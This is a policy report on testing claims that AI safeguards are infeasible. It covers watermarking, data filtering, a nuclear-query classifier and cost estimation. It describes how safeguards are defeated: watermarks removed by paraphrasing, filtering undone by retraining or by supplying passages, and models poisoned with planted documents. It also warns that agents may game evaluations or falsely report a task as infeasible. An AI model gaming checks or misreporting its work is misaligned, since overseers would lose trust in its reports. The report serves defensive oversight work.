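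| Metadata | Attaches a digitally signed record to a document | Copying and pasting removes it | Negligible |
| Logging | Stores everything the model writes and searches it later | Conflicts with users' privacy rights | Moderate |
| Detection | Looks for traces that AI writing leaves by itself | Performs poorly on unfamiliar topics and rewritten text | Limited |

Each method came close to meeting some of the requirements, but none met them all. For example, forging signed metadata requires the provider's private key, but anyone can remove the metadata. The methods work across providers only if the providers agree on standards. Combining a watermark with metadata helps, although an attacker can still remove the metadata and then alter the text.

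Puccetti also addressed the strongest theoretical support for the sceptics. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proved that no text watermark can withstand every attack if the attacker can judge a text's quality and keep making small changes that preserve it. Enough of these changes will erase any mark. A year later, Harel-Canada and colleagues tried the attack and found that watermarks could resist it in practice. The proof holds under its assumptions, but real attackers do not seem to satisfy them very well. Puccetti therefore gave more weight to tests than to theory.

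Puccetti concluded that watermarking a text takes little computing compared with generating it, and that providers should be able to sustain the expense. If this is right, providers have little basis for objecting that watermarking is too expensive.

### How good the evidence was

The study's conclusion about computing overhead is probably correct but not well supported. Puccetti ranked the methods by overhead without measuring it. "Limited" means that a method adds less computing than the model needs to work out the probabilities for one token. That could be anything from a fraction of 1% to nearly 100%, so an official with a 5% ceiling on inference overhead couldn't tell whether watermarking would meet it.

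The study's only cost figures are in a table of April 2025 list prices for reading and writing a token with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. On average, reading a token cost about 29% as much as writing one. The table has small errors. The ratios for Anthropic and Mistral appear to be swapped, and Claude 3.7's output is listed at $10 per million tokens, when Anthropic charged $15. More seriously, the study treats checking a passage as costing roughly the same as generating a single token. At the table's prices, having a model read a 1,000-token passage would cost as much as writing about 290 tokens. Neither figure is a good guide to the cost of detecting watermarks, because watermark detectors don't have to run the model, and list prices also include profit margins.

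Puccetti tested six watermarks using two small, openly available models with 1.3 and 8 billion parameters. The detectors were set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

| Test | Share of marked texts detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 96–100% |
| 50 tokens, unedited | 83–96% |
| Half the words replaced with synonyms | 48–99.5% |

These results are useful, especially the wide range in the last row, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of watermark. However, there is a scale gap, meaning that the technique was tested on a model of a different size from those the rule would cover. A false alarm rate of 1% is also too high for many purposes. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays written by students themselves would wrongly suspect about 100. Participants at the Commission's workshop suggested a stricter limit, and Puccetti agrees that a large provider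 might need a rate of 1 in a million.

Puccetti was open about all this. The study describes the tests as illustrative and states that nobody had peer-reviewed the assessment.

### From the studies to the code

A separate group of independent experts drew up the code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). They published a first draft in December 2025, a second in March 2026 and the final version on 10 June. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, traces what changed. The drafters took account of written comments from many sides, so it is often impossible to say whose argument led to a change, but the studies show which changes had technical support.

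| Term in the final code | Support in the studies | Signs of industry influence |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of marking where one is not enough | Strong; the text and audio studies both advise it | None obvious |
| One layer for free-form text | Strong; plain text cannot carry metadata | It also spares providers work |
| No watermark needed for text under 200 tokens | Partial; detection weakens in short texts, but mostly well below 200 | Drafters discussed the threshold with major providers |
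| Logging optional, where the first draft required it "where necessary" | Good, because of the privacy problem | It also saves providers storage |
| Watermark detection that works across providers by 2 February 2027 | Good for the aim, none for the date | Workshop participants had called a single central checking service too demanding |
| Smaller providers may charge heavy users of their detectors | None; Puccetti thought users should not pay | It helps firms with under a million monthly users |

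Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained the 200-token threshold by saying that watermarking harms the quality of only very short texts. She also said that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. Puccetti's study instead rates the effect of watermarking on quality as imperceptible, without setting a length below which this changes. Detection did get worse in the short texts Puccetti tested, but even at 50 tokens the detectors caught at least 83% of them.

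On that evidence, the drafters could have chosen a threshold nearer 50 tokens if they accepted a false alarm rate of 1%. If they wanted a rate of about 1 in a million, 200 tokens is easy to defend, because an average passage with a strong watermark already needs well over 100 tokens to be detected at that rate. The threshold may therefore be sensible, but the public explanation for it is weak, so an official who inherits it should ask to see the calculation.

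The drafters kept the aim for detection but let providers choose how to meet it. Puccetti had proposed a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, that would pass a suspect text to each provider's own detector. The code lets providers do something similar through a standard interface, put a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, share a detector run by a consortium, or find another equally effective solution. The second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in all audio, images and video, but the drafters later made this one of the options. Puccetti had found that such watermarks are less robust for text.

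The Commission published the studies on 8 May 2026, after both drafts of the code and only a month before the final version. Workshop attendees knew the preliminary conclusions, but others had to comment on the drafts without seeing the evidence.

The code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), but signing has an advantage because enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code (European Commission, *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice*). Expert drafters have turned "as far as this is technically feasible" into specific measures that a company can follow and an inspector can check.

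### Marking in practice

The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Older systems had until 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so marking has been compulsory across the market for only three days.

Anthropic signed early, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking the output of every model it launches in the EU from 2 August onwards. According to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company applies the marks worldwide, using a watermark in text and signed metadata in image files. Android Authority, a technology news site, reports that the text watermark works best on longer passages and less well on factual ones.

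Anthropic says that the watermark has no practical effect on quality and, because it adds no tokens, doesn't make Claude more expensive to run. Uuk reports that Bontcheva and another co-chair, Dino Pedreschi, rejected some users' complaint that changing a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Google has better evidence on quality. In 2024 it compared nearly 20 million Gemini answers with and without the watermark, and users rated them about equally. Google was testing its own product, but the sample was large. Raschka, an independent AI researcher, points out that the method works while the model is writing and requires no retraining, which supports the view that it is cheap.

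Claude and Gemini show that a large provider can watermark text at little cost. The watermark's reliability is less certain. Raschka expects that rewriting a text with another model that adds no watermark would remove it. Anthropic had not yet published its detection tools when *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026) described the plans on 11 August, so outsiders could not measure how often the watermark survives. Android Authority adds that Anthropic's key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. It cannot be used to prove that a human wrote something or to recognise the output of another company's model, so the February deadline for shared detection will be important.

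The mark can also mislead readers about who did the work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press officer who uses Claude only to tidy up or translate a draft may have the document marked as AI output. The Act exempts standard editing, but Puccetti pointed out that nobody has defined where such assistance ends, and found no method that could tell it apart from writing.

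### Australia's trial of age checks

Australia tested finished age-checking products. In 2024 its government was planning to keep children under 16 off social media, and critics objected that platforms couldn't identify those children without collecting everyone's identity documents. The government funded the Age Assurance Technology Trial and hired the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing company, to lead it.

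Forty-eight vendors volunteered more than 60 products, which variously checked documents, estimated age from a face, inferred it from other records or relied on parents. The testers compared each vendor's claims with its documentation, interviewed staff, ran the products themselves and tried some on pupils in schools.

The trial's final report in 2025 found no substantial technological obstacle to age checks, but also no single product that suited every purpose. Face scans were least useful near the age limit, where they mattered most. The broadcaster ABC reported in June 2025 that the scans had estimated pupils' ages to within 18 months in only 85% of cases. A platform that relies on them therefore needs a second check for anyone who looks about 16. The trial also revealed that some vendors were preparing to keep users' data in case regulators or the police asked for it later, although nobody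 had told them to. Vendors would have been unlikely to advertise this.

The trial showed what is possible better than what is typical, because companies with poor products had little reason to enter. Parliament passed the ban in November 2024, when the trial had barely started, so the results could only affect how platforms carried it out. The ban took effect in December 2025, and by mid-January platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that platforms could act on a large scale, but the figure doesn't measure how many children stayed or came back.

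### Britain's dispute over encrypted messages

Britain's Online Safety Bill proposed to let Ofcom, the communications regulator, order services to detect child sexual abuse images, even in private messages. WhatsApp and Signal said they could not do this without undermining end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient can read it, not the company that carries it. Signal threatened to leave the country. Most of the independent experts agreed with the companies about the encryption.

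Supporters of the bill proposed client-side scanning, in which the phone compares each picture with a list of known abuse images before it encrypts the message. Engineers can build this. Apple designed a version for its photo service in 2021 but abandoned it after heavy criticism. The companies disputed whether anyone could scan messages and also keep them confidential.

In 2021 the UK government gave five teams up to £85,000 each to build prototypes. REPHRAIN, a publicly funded research centre led from the University of Bristol, invited comments on its evaluation criteria and then evaluated the prototypes. In 2023 its director said that the tools would compromise everybody's privacy and had no built-in safeguard against someone using them for other kinds of surveillance.

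The weakness of five prototypes doesn't show that a better one is impossible. That July, nearly 70 security researchers signed an open letter with a more general argument. A useful scanner has to report what it finds to someone other than the recipient, and whoever controls its list of targets decides what it looks for. Greater accuracy or a different design would not change this, because the difficulty comes from the requirement itself.

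Some experts disagreed. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at Britain's signals intelligence agency and its cyber security centre, had written in 2022 that they saw no reason why such scanning could not be safe in many situations. They discussed safeguards such as having child protection groups in several countries agree on the list. This would make abuse of the system less likely, but it wouldn't restore the original confidentiality. Much of the remaining disagreement was therefore about how much privacy to give up to protect children.

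In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only if it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum accuracy standards. The power stayed in the Act, but the companies had won the technical argument for the time being.

### Choosing experts and handling their interests

A government needs people who break safeguards as well as people who build them. A watermark's designer can say whether it works on untouched text, but someone who has spent months removing watermarks has a better idea of how long it will last in use. Puccetti was a good choice because of his co-written research on how to fool software that detects AI text. It would have been better still to commission a second person to challenge the conclusions before the drafters relied on them. This would have cost little and probably caught the errors in the price table.

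What the contract asks for matters almost as much as the choice of expert. The Commission asked for a survey of the state of the art and received a careful one with ratings. It could also have asked the experts to measure the inference overhead of one watermark on one large model and the false alarm rate at several text lengths. Those two measurements would have resolved most of the remaining uncertainty about the code's treatment of text.

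Financial interests need the strictest treatment. The company that led Australia's trial certifies age-check products, so it gains business if governments decide that they work. Its findings may be sound, and few organisations without such ties would have had the equipment and experience to run the trial. The government could have reduced this concern by paying an unconnected laboratory to repeat a sample of the tests. Britain kept these roles further apart, since the teams that built the scanners did not grade them.

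Prior opinions are harder to avoid. In 2023 Pedreschi co-wrote a paper arguing that providers should have to supply a means of detection before releasing a generative model, and he later co-chaired the drafting of a code that requires one. Many of the researchers who signed the British letter had defended encryption for years. This should not count against them, because people who know a subject well usually have views on it, and a panel with no prior opinions would probably lack expertise. It is more practical to disclose such views, appoint at least one qualified person who holds the opposite view, and publish any dissent with the main findings.

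Experts should publish their criteria before they see the results, as REPHRAIN did, and governments should release commissioned studies before consulting on rules that depend on those studies. Governments should also keep a public record of each change made in response to a company's comments, along with any evidence the company gave. Freshfields listed the changes between drafts of the marking code, but nobody can tell from the list whether a provider had supplied new measurements or had simply objected.

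## Building and testing the technique in a government laboratory

Puccetti rated text watermarking as needing little computing without measuring how much it used. A government with its own laboratory can measure this and try to build safeguards that developers call impossible. If the laboratory's version of a safeguard meets the threshold under the conditions in the specification, the laboratory has shown that the safeguard is possible. The developer can still object to the cost, the deadline or the differences between the laboratory's model and its own, but these are narrower claims, and officials can test each one. An expert's opinion rarely settles whether a safeguard is possible, because a developer can usually find another expert who disagrees.

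Officials who build a technique themselves also learn which parts of it are difficult. A team that has spent a month building its own classifier can judge much better whether a company's four failed versions were serious attempts.

### The vehicle laboratory in Ann Arbor

EPA has run a vehicle laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, since the early 1970s. The agency relied on a 2011 simulation study by the engineering consultancy Ricardo for its greenhouse gas standards for cars of model years 2017 to 2025. The laboratory then developed its own simulation, ALPHA, and fed it measurements from real cars.

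1. Engineers remove the engine and transmission from a recent car and measure each on a separate test stand.
2. They turn the engine measurements into a map of how much fuel the engine burns at each speed and load.
3. ALPHA uses the map to simulate the whole car over standard driving cycles.
4. The engineers reassemble the car, test it, and correct the simulation where the two disagree.

By 2017 EPA had checked ALPHA against more than 25 recent vehicles, engines and transmissions. It used both the tests and the simulations to assess technologies that could help cars meet its standards. For example, *Estimating GHG Reduction from Combinations of Current Best-Available and Future Powertrain* (2016) describes simulations of a midsized car that combined the best components on sale with others still in development. ALPHA could therefore estimate how one car would perform with several companies'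 best components, which a comparison of firms cannot show. EPA's *Peer Review of ALPHA Full Vehicle Simulation Model* (2016) records an outside review of the model that year. Cost estimates came from other work, including teardown studies, in which engineers take a product apart and price its components.

The laboratory has also built vehicles. In 2006 EPA and several companies, including UPS, presented a delivery van that stored braking energy in pressurised hydraulic fluid instead of a battery. In laboratory tests it went 60–70% further on a gallon in city driving. The demonstration showed that the design was technically feasible but not whether it was economical, and the design never became common.

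Good measurements did not always determine policy. In January 2017 EPA concluded, partly on the laboratory's evidence, that car makers could meet the standards for 2022 to 2025. A new administration withdrew that conclusion in April 2018, and its proposal to weaken the standards relied on a different model.

The laboratory is still open in 2026 and, according to EPA (2026), certifies new vehicles and engines, tests engines already in use and analyses fuels. But on 12 February EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which it needed to regulate those emissions from new vehicles. This removed the main regulatory purpose of ALPHA, which was designed to estimate greenhouse gas emissions. The laboratory has also lost staff. In *AFGE union workers at Ann Arbor's EPA lab face continuing challenges* (Longoria, 2025), Tricia Paff, an officer of the employees' union,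 said that several of those who left were national experts in work that only one or two people in the country know how to do. A union has an interest in making such losses sound serious, but they are consistent with the agency-wide decline reported in Inside Climate News' *EPA Hits 40-Year Lows in Staffing*.

That July, EPA proposed easing its rules for 2027 truck engines and letting manufacturers keep selling current products while they finish developing new ones. Reuters' *US EPA proposes easing Biden heavy-truck emissions rules* (2026) reports that the agency cited "technical challenges" in some development programmes, an infeasibility claim that its laboratory could help to check. Eight environmental groups objected to the proposal in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026). EPA also wanted to stop requiring trucks to lose power when they run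 out of the fluid that cleans their exhaust, and the groups wrote that it had made no attempt to measure the extra pollution. They calculated that if only 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, emissions of nitrogen oxides would rise by 2.4 to 4.3 million US tons between 2027 and 2055. This complaint concerns the pollution, not whether the manufacturers' difficulties are real. If the groups are right, it still shows that a laboratory is of little help when an agency's leaders don't use it to investigate the question.

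### Recalculating a reactor's safety

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, can't melt a reactor to test its designer's safety analysis, but it can repeat the analysis with its own software. NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes how the programs are used together. FAST calculates the temperature, pressure and deformation of the fuel and its metal cladding in normal operation. Those results become the starting conditions for TRACE, which simulates an accident such as a loss of coolant, while PARCS calculates the reactor's power from moment to moment. Staff can then check whether the cladding stays below the legal limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). To study what happens after the core starts to melt, they use MELCOR, which estimates how much radioactive material would escape.

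They also vary the inputs to see which ones change the answer. This matters most for new types of fuel, where a lack of test data makes every result less certain. The commission's software is independent, but its inputs are only partly so because it is getting some of the missing data from the companies that sell the fuel.

National laboratories do much of this work with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Idaho National Laboratory and a contractor helped NRC staff simulate possible accidents at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, and Sandia National Laboratories worked with the NRC on three studies of how uncertain such estimates are. The NRC's research office remained after a reorganisation in 2026, and the NRC expects it to draw on related work at the laboratories.

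Owning the software is not enough if staff accept an applicant's calculations too readily. In 1995 an anonymous letter alleged that the Maine Yankee plant had used a flawed computer analysis to justify running at higher power. The commission sent in a team the following summer. According to NRC (1997), one issue raised by the team's report was whether the commission had adequately reviewed such software.

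A laboratory has to train a language model to find out what knowledge the model will contain. Engineers have tested the physics used in reactor software for decades, but no comparable equations predict what a model will learn from training.

### Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data

Anybody who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, and a few hundred steps of retraining were enough to undo most earlier safeguards. A developer could therefore have claimed, with good evidence, that nobody could build a lasting safeguard into such a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether a model would resist retraining for longer if it had never learned the dangerous material. The researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and at AISI, so this is one of the few cases where a government body helped build an AI safeguard from scratch.

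They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter had two stages. A program searched for 6,178 technical terms linked to biological threats and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the collection. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. For some models, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. Building and running the full filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

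The team tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. It first removed questions that a model could guess from the answer options alone. In a harder version of the test, the model never saw the options together. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions.

| Test | No filter | Word list only | Word list and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
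| Threat-related biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Threat-related biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown. A developer and a regulator could therefore each quote a true figure and reach different conclusions. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

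The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and running it for longer would cost little. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good training material, because their dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. But the papers came from PubMed, a public database, so a determined attacker might assemble something similar for less.

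Filtering did not stop other attacks. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the request, the filtered models used it. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied passages. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour such as toxicity. Removing toxic text from the training data of some smaller models gave them little extra resistance to retraining and made them easier to manipulate with examples in the request.

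A $476,000 computing contract covered all of the team's training runs. A government might spend far more than that debating whether such a safeguard was possible.

### What later filtering studies add

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) has since tested filtering on more model sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. It tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, and found that filtering individual tokens did less damage to biology than filtering whole documents. At the largest size, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for applying the method to larger models.

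*DETER* (2026) compared filtering with a method called suppression, which also trains the model against the unwanted material. In the largest model tested, of just over a billion parameters, retraining on 100,000 tokens of medical text undid the effect of filtering, and 2.09 million tokens undid suppression. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used, but the results are compatible because the tests were different. *DETER* tested when the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested when it could answer questions about biological threats. A specification that requires a model to "resist retraining" would have to name the test, because the same model could pass one test and fail another.

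In October 2026, it was still unclear how durable the effects of data filtering are in protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) sets out a design that a government laboratory could copy. The laboratory would train the same model at several sizes with different amounts of filtering, then measure how much computing it takes to recover what the filter removed.

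### A classifier for questions about nuclear weapons

An AI company that wants to block questions about nuclear weapons design isn't allowed to know exactly what to look for. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, does know, and its staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic an unclassified list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy.

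Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and wrote test conversations based on examples from NNSA. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the conversations correctly, and the two sides repeated this until the results improved. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

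The lack of false alarms in the test is only weak evidence that they are rare. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts, and Anthropic gives the overall accuracy as 96.2%. If all the errors were missed weapons queries, such queries made up about 73% of the test (3.8/5.2), which leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. With so few, the true false alarm rate could still have been nearly 4% (3/80). Almost every real conversation is harmless, so even a much lower rate could produce far more false alarms than real finds.

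When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

The project shows that such a filter can work, but it was a joint effort and not an independent check, because Anthropic built the classifier and also wrote most of its test. NNSA could have strengthened the result by testing the classifier on a few hundred prompts of its own that the company never saw, including some that disguised their purpose. The project also shows that a government can change whether a technique is feasible. Without the list, a company could truthfully have said that it had no way to build the filter.

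Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could do the same. Little of the work that NIST listed for CAISSI's teams in September 2026 involved building safeguards.

### A procedure for testing a technique

A laboratory could begin cheaply and spend more only if the early results justify it.

1. **Try it on a small model.** Train one model with the technique and an otherwise identical one without it, and use a harmless subject in place of the dangerous one. This should show within weeks whether the idea works at all.
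2. **Repeat it at several sizes.** Four or more sizes, covering at least a hundredfold range of computing, are enough to show whether the effect grows, shrinks or stays the same. The test has to be identical each time.
3. **Extrapolate, and check the extrapolation.** Fit a trend to all the sizes except the largest, write down what it predicts for the largest, and only then train that model.
4. **Measure the harm to usefulness at every size.** Include subjects close to the one under restriction, since general tests can miss damage there.

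Suppose a filter sets models back by a factor of 10 at 100 million parameters, 30 at 300 million and 90 at 900 million. The factor grows in proportion to size, so it should reach 270 at 2.7 billion. If the laboratory then measures 260, the prediction was close, which supports the trend. If it measures 110, the factor has started to grow more slowly than the trend predicts, and nobody should use the trend to predict the effect on a model a hundred times larger.

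Even a good trend gives less certain predictions as models get larger than those tested. If the effect grows as size to the power b, and b could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, then a prediction for a model 100 times larger could be wrong by a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5. For a model 1,000 times larger, the factor is about 4. Officials should consider that range when making decisions, along with the possibility that the trend will not hold.

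The word list in *Deep Ignorance* illustrates the fourth step. In one of the researchers' checks, it caught 98% of the documents it was meant to find, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. This loss barely showed up in the general tests, but a biology teacher might notice it, as might a vaccine researcher who needs a model that understands viruses. For a closed model, a company could partly remedy this by giving verified researchers access to a database of the missing material. This would work because a filtered model can still use information that somebody supplies, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering.

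### The scale gap

The hardest objection for a government laboratory to answer is that its models are too small. A convenient yardstick is the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses large-scale risks. Training compute is usually estimated as six operations per parameter per training token.

| Study | Largest model | Approximate training computing | Share of the EU threshold |
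|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 2 × 10^22 | 1/440 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 1/25,000 |
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion | 1 × 10^20 | 1/80,000 |

Small models also limit what a laboratory can test. Rathi and Radford studied medicine because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, and below 1.8 billion parameters their models were too weak for the question-and-answer tests to reveal anything. Applying a result about medical knowledge in a small model to weapons knowledge in a large one therefore assumes that the result holds for both a different subject and a larger model. *DETER* makes the same reservation about its own trends.

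Testing on a larger model can change the result in either direction. Filtering should take a smaller share of the computing, because it depends mainly on the amount of text, while training depends on both the amount of text and the size of the model. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the filter from *Deep Ignorance* would take about 0.08% of the training computing instead of 0.83%. This estimate would weaken a developer's claim that filtering is too expensive for its largest models.

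In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training text to give a model a hidden flaw. AISI and Anthropic tested this in what *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) calls the largest study of its kind, and found that about 250 documents were enough for models of both 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the text, which would make larger models safer. A filter that misses a fixed percentage of dangerous documents will leave more of them behind as the collection grows, and the extra clean text may not make up for them. However, Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier works well in larger models if it errs on the side of removing too much.

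A developer may well be right that a technique fails at full size, but it should be able to show at what size the technique stops working. Companies normally train a series of smaller models before a large one, so they can apply the technique to each model in the series and report the results. Officials could also write the test, give the developer the code and watch it run the test on a model that no public laboratory could afford to train. Pointing out that the government has a smaller computer, without offering results or a reason, does not show that the technique fails at full size.

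### When the laboratory fails

A laboratory's failure to make a technique work is better evidence about its own attempt than about the technique. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, tried to strengthen their filtered models by training them on false information about biological threats, after Anthropic had implanted false beliefs in an earlier experiment. The training barely slowed the retraining attacks, and the models' scores on threat-related questions often rose. The researchers suspect that their documents were too disconnected to teach a coherent falsehood and that the biological vocabulary helped the models guess, so another laboratory with better documents might succeed.

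Filtering has a mixed record. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions one version that researchers found ineffective on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. The paper also criticises developers for often not reporting how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests a partial explanation, which is that filtering seems to limit broad areas of knowledge better than narrow behaviours.

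The more likely a team was to succeed with a feasible technique, the more its failure should count as evidence that the technique is infeasible. Suppose officials think a technique has a 50% chance of being feasible. If a small team would make a feasible technique work 40% of the time, its failure lowers that chance only to about 38%. Failure by a large, experienced team that would succeed 90% of the time lowers it to about 9%. Officials can partly gauge a team's ability by asking it to reproduce a safeguard that already works elsewhere. If it can't, its failure with the new technique is no evidence about whether the technique is feasible. Officials should also publish failed attempts in enough detail for others to find mistakes, and invite the developer to look for them too, although the developer has little reason to find any.

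### AI agents as testers

A small laboratory could attempt much more if AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, but officials should check the results the agents report.

An AI agent can make a safeguard look better than it is. Bengio and colleagues found that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often than before, so an agent that has to reach a threshold may build a classifier that passes the laboratory's test but stops few real attacks. An agent might also give up too early and blame an obstacle that doesn't exist, which would give the laboratory a false report that the safeguard is infeasible.

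Some precautions take little effort. Staff can describe the same task to several agents in different ways, with and without mentioning safety, to see whether the wording changes the quality of the work. They can include a few problems with known solutions to see whether agents report failure when they could have succeeded. They should also use models from more than one company and avoid relying on a model from the developer whose claim they are checking. Even with these precautions, an agent's failures are less informative than its successes. If an agent delivers a classifier, staff can test whether it works by running it on unpublished requests. If the agent reports that no classifier can meet the threshold, staff should not count that as evidence until a person has reviewed the logs and repeated the attempt.

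## Estimating the cost independently

A developer can object that a classifier costs too much even after a government laboratory has built a working one. The developer's accounts may not include the relevant cost, because it may never have costed the version that officials have in mind. Officials can make their own estimate by dividing the safeguard into parts, pricing each part from sources the developer doesn't control, and adding up the results. American regulators developed a similar method for cars.

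### Taking cars apart

EPA hired the engineering firm FEV to estimate how much fuel-saving technologies add to the cost of making a car. *Teardown-Based Cost Assessment for Use in Setting Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards* (2012) describes the method, which FEV developed with its subcontractor Munro & Associates and engineers from EPA's Ann Arbor laboratory.

1. The engineers choose two designs with similar driving performance, one with the new technology and one without.
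2. They take both apart, down to single pieces.
3. They price the material in each piece and the process that made it.
4. They make the same assumptions for both designs about production volume, year and factory location, then subtract one total from the other.

FEV's *Light-Duty Technology Cost Analysis* (2010) applied this to four new powertrains and four existing ones. Anybody can buy a car, so the estimate doesn't depend on the manufacturer's cooperation. A manufacturer that thinks the total is too low can also point to the piece whose price is wrong. But the work is slow, and EPA itself called the approach "complex and time-consuming" in a peer review, organised by ICF International, of the hybrid car studies.

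Taking a car apart reveals only the direct manufacturing cost of its parts, not what the company spent on research, managers or warranties. EPA estimated these indirect costs with multipliers, which its *Transportation and Climate* describes as varying with the complexity of the technology and the time frame. If a part costs $400 to make and the multiplier is 1.3, the estimate becomes $520. The multiplier is easier to dispute than the $400 because nobody can find it by taking a car apart.

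The cost estimate also depends on the baseline. For one set of standards, the agencies started from an imaginary car with very basic equipment, such as a four-speed automatic gearbox. The National Research Council's *Cost, Effectiveness, and Deployment of Fuel Economy Technologies for Light-Duty Vehicles* (2015) points out that very few cars of the 2008 model year were that basic. The agencies therefore had to identify what equipment each car already had. Otherwise they would have counted the cost of that equipment as a cost of the new rule.

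### Learning curves

A teardown gives the cost at one moment, but many products get cheaper as firms make more of them. In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build a plane fell by about 20% each time a factory's total output doubled. The usual formula for this pattern is

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b sets how fast the cost falls. A 20% fall per doubling means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. After five doublings the factory has made 32 units, and the cost is 0.8^5, or about a third of the first.

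The result depends heavily on the rate. If cost falls 10% per doubling, 59% of the initial cost would remain after five doublings, while a 30% fall would leave only 17%. The result also depends on how much firms have already made. A supplier that has made a million units has to make another million to get the next 20% cost reduction, so an official who treats a mature product as new will overestimate the savings.

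Some costs don't follow the learning curve. Raw materials may get more expensive as demand for them grows. Experience helps less when every unit has a different design, or when experienced staff leave between orders. French nuclear reactors became more expensive to build as the country built more of them, partly because the designs grew larger and more complex. People also tend to fit learning curves to products that succeeded, which makes costs appear to fall faster than they typically do.

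Learning curves are hard to apply to AI safeguards because it is unclear what n should count. Running a classifier on the billionth request takes as much computing as running it on the first, unless somebody redesigns it. Redesigns can cut the cost enormously, but they come at irregular intervals that no formula predicts, and new attacks can push the cost back up. Officials can reasonably use a learning curve for specialised hardware. For software safeguards, they would be safer using the latest measured cost and asking what redesigns are already under way.

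### What a safeguard costs

A developer that adds a safeguard may have to pay for extra training, engineering time and a delayed release, and then for inference overhead and false refusals as long as the safeguard runs. The yearly cost is roughly

(T + E + D) / Y + h × I + f × Q × v

The values in the last column are for an imaginary provider that spends $1 billion a year on inference. Only the figures for h and f come from published measurements.

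| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Extra training, including training the classifier | $5 million |
| E | Engineering and red-teaming time | $15 million |
| D | Profit lost for good because of a late release | $10 million |
| Y | Years until the safeguard needs replacing | 1 |
| h | Inference overhead | 23.7% or 1% |
| I | Yearly spending on inference | $1 billion |
| f | Extra false refusals, as a share of requests | 0.38% or 0.05% |
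| Q | Requests a year | 100 billion |
| v | Loss from one false refusal | 10 cents |

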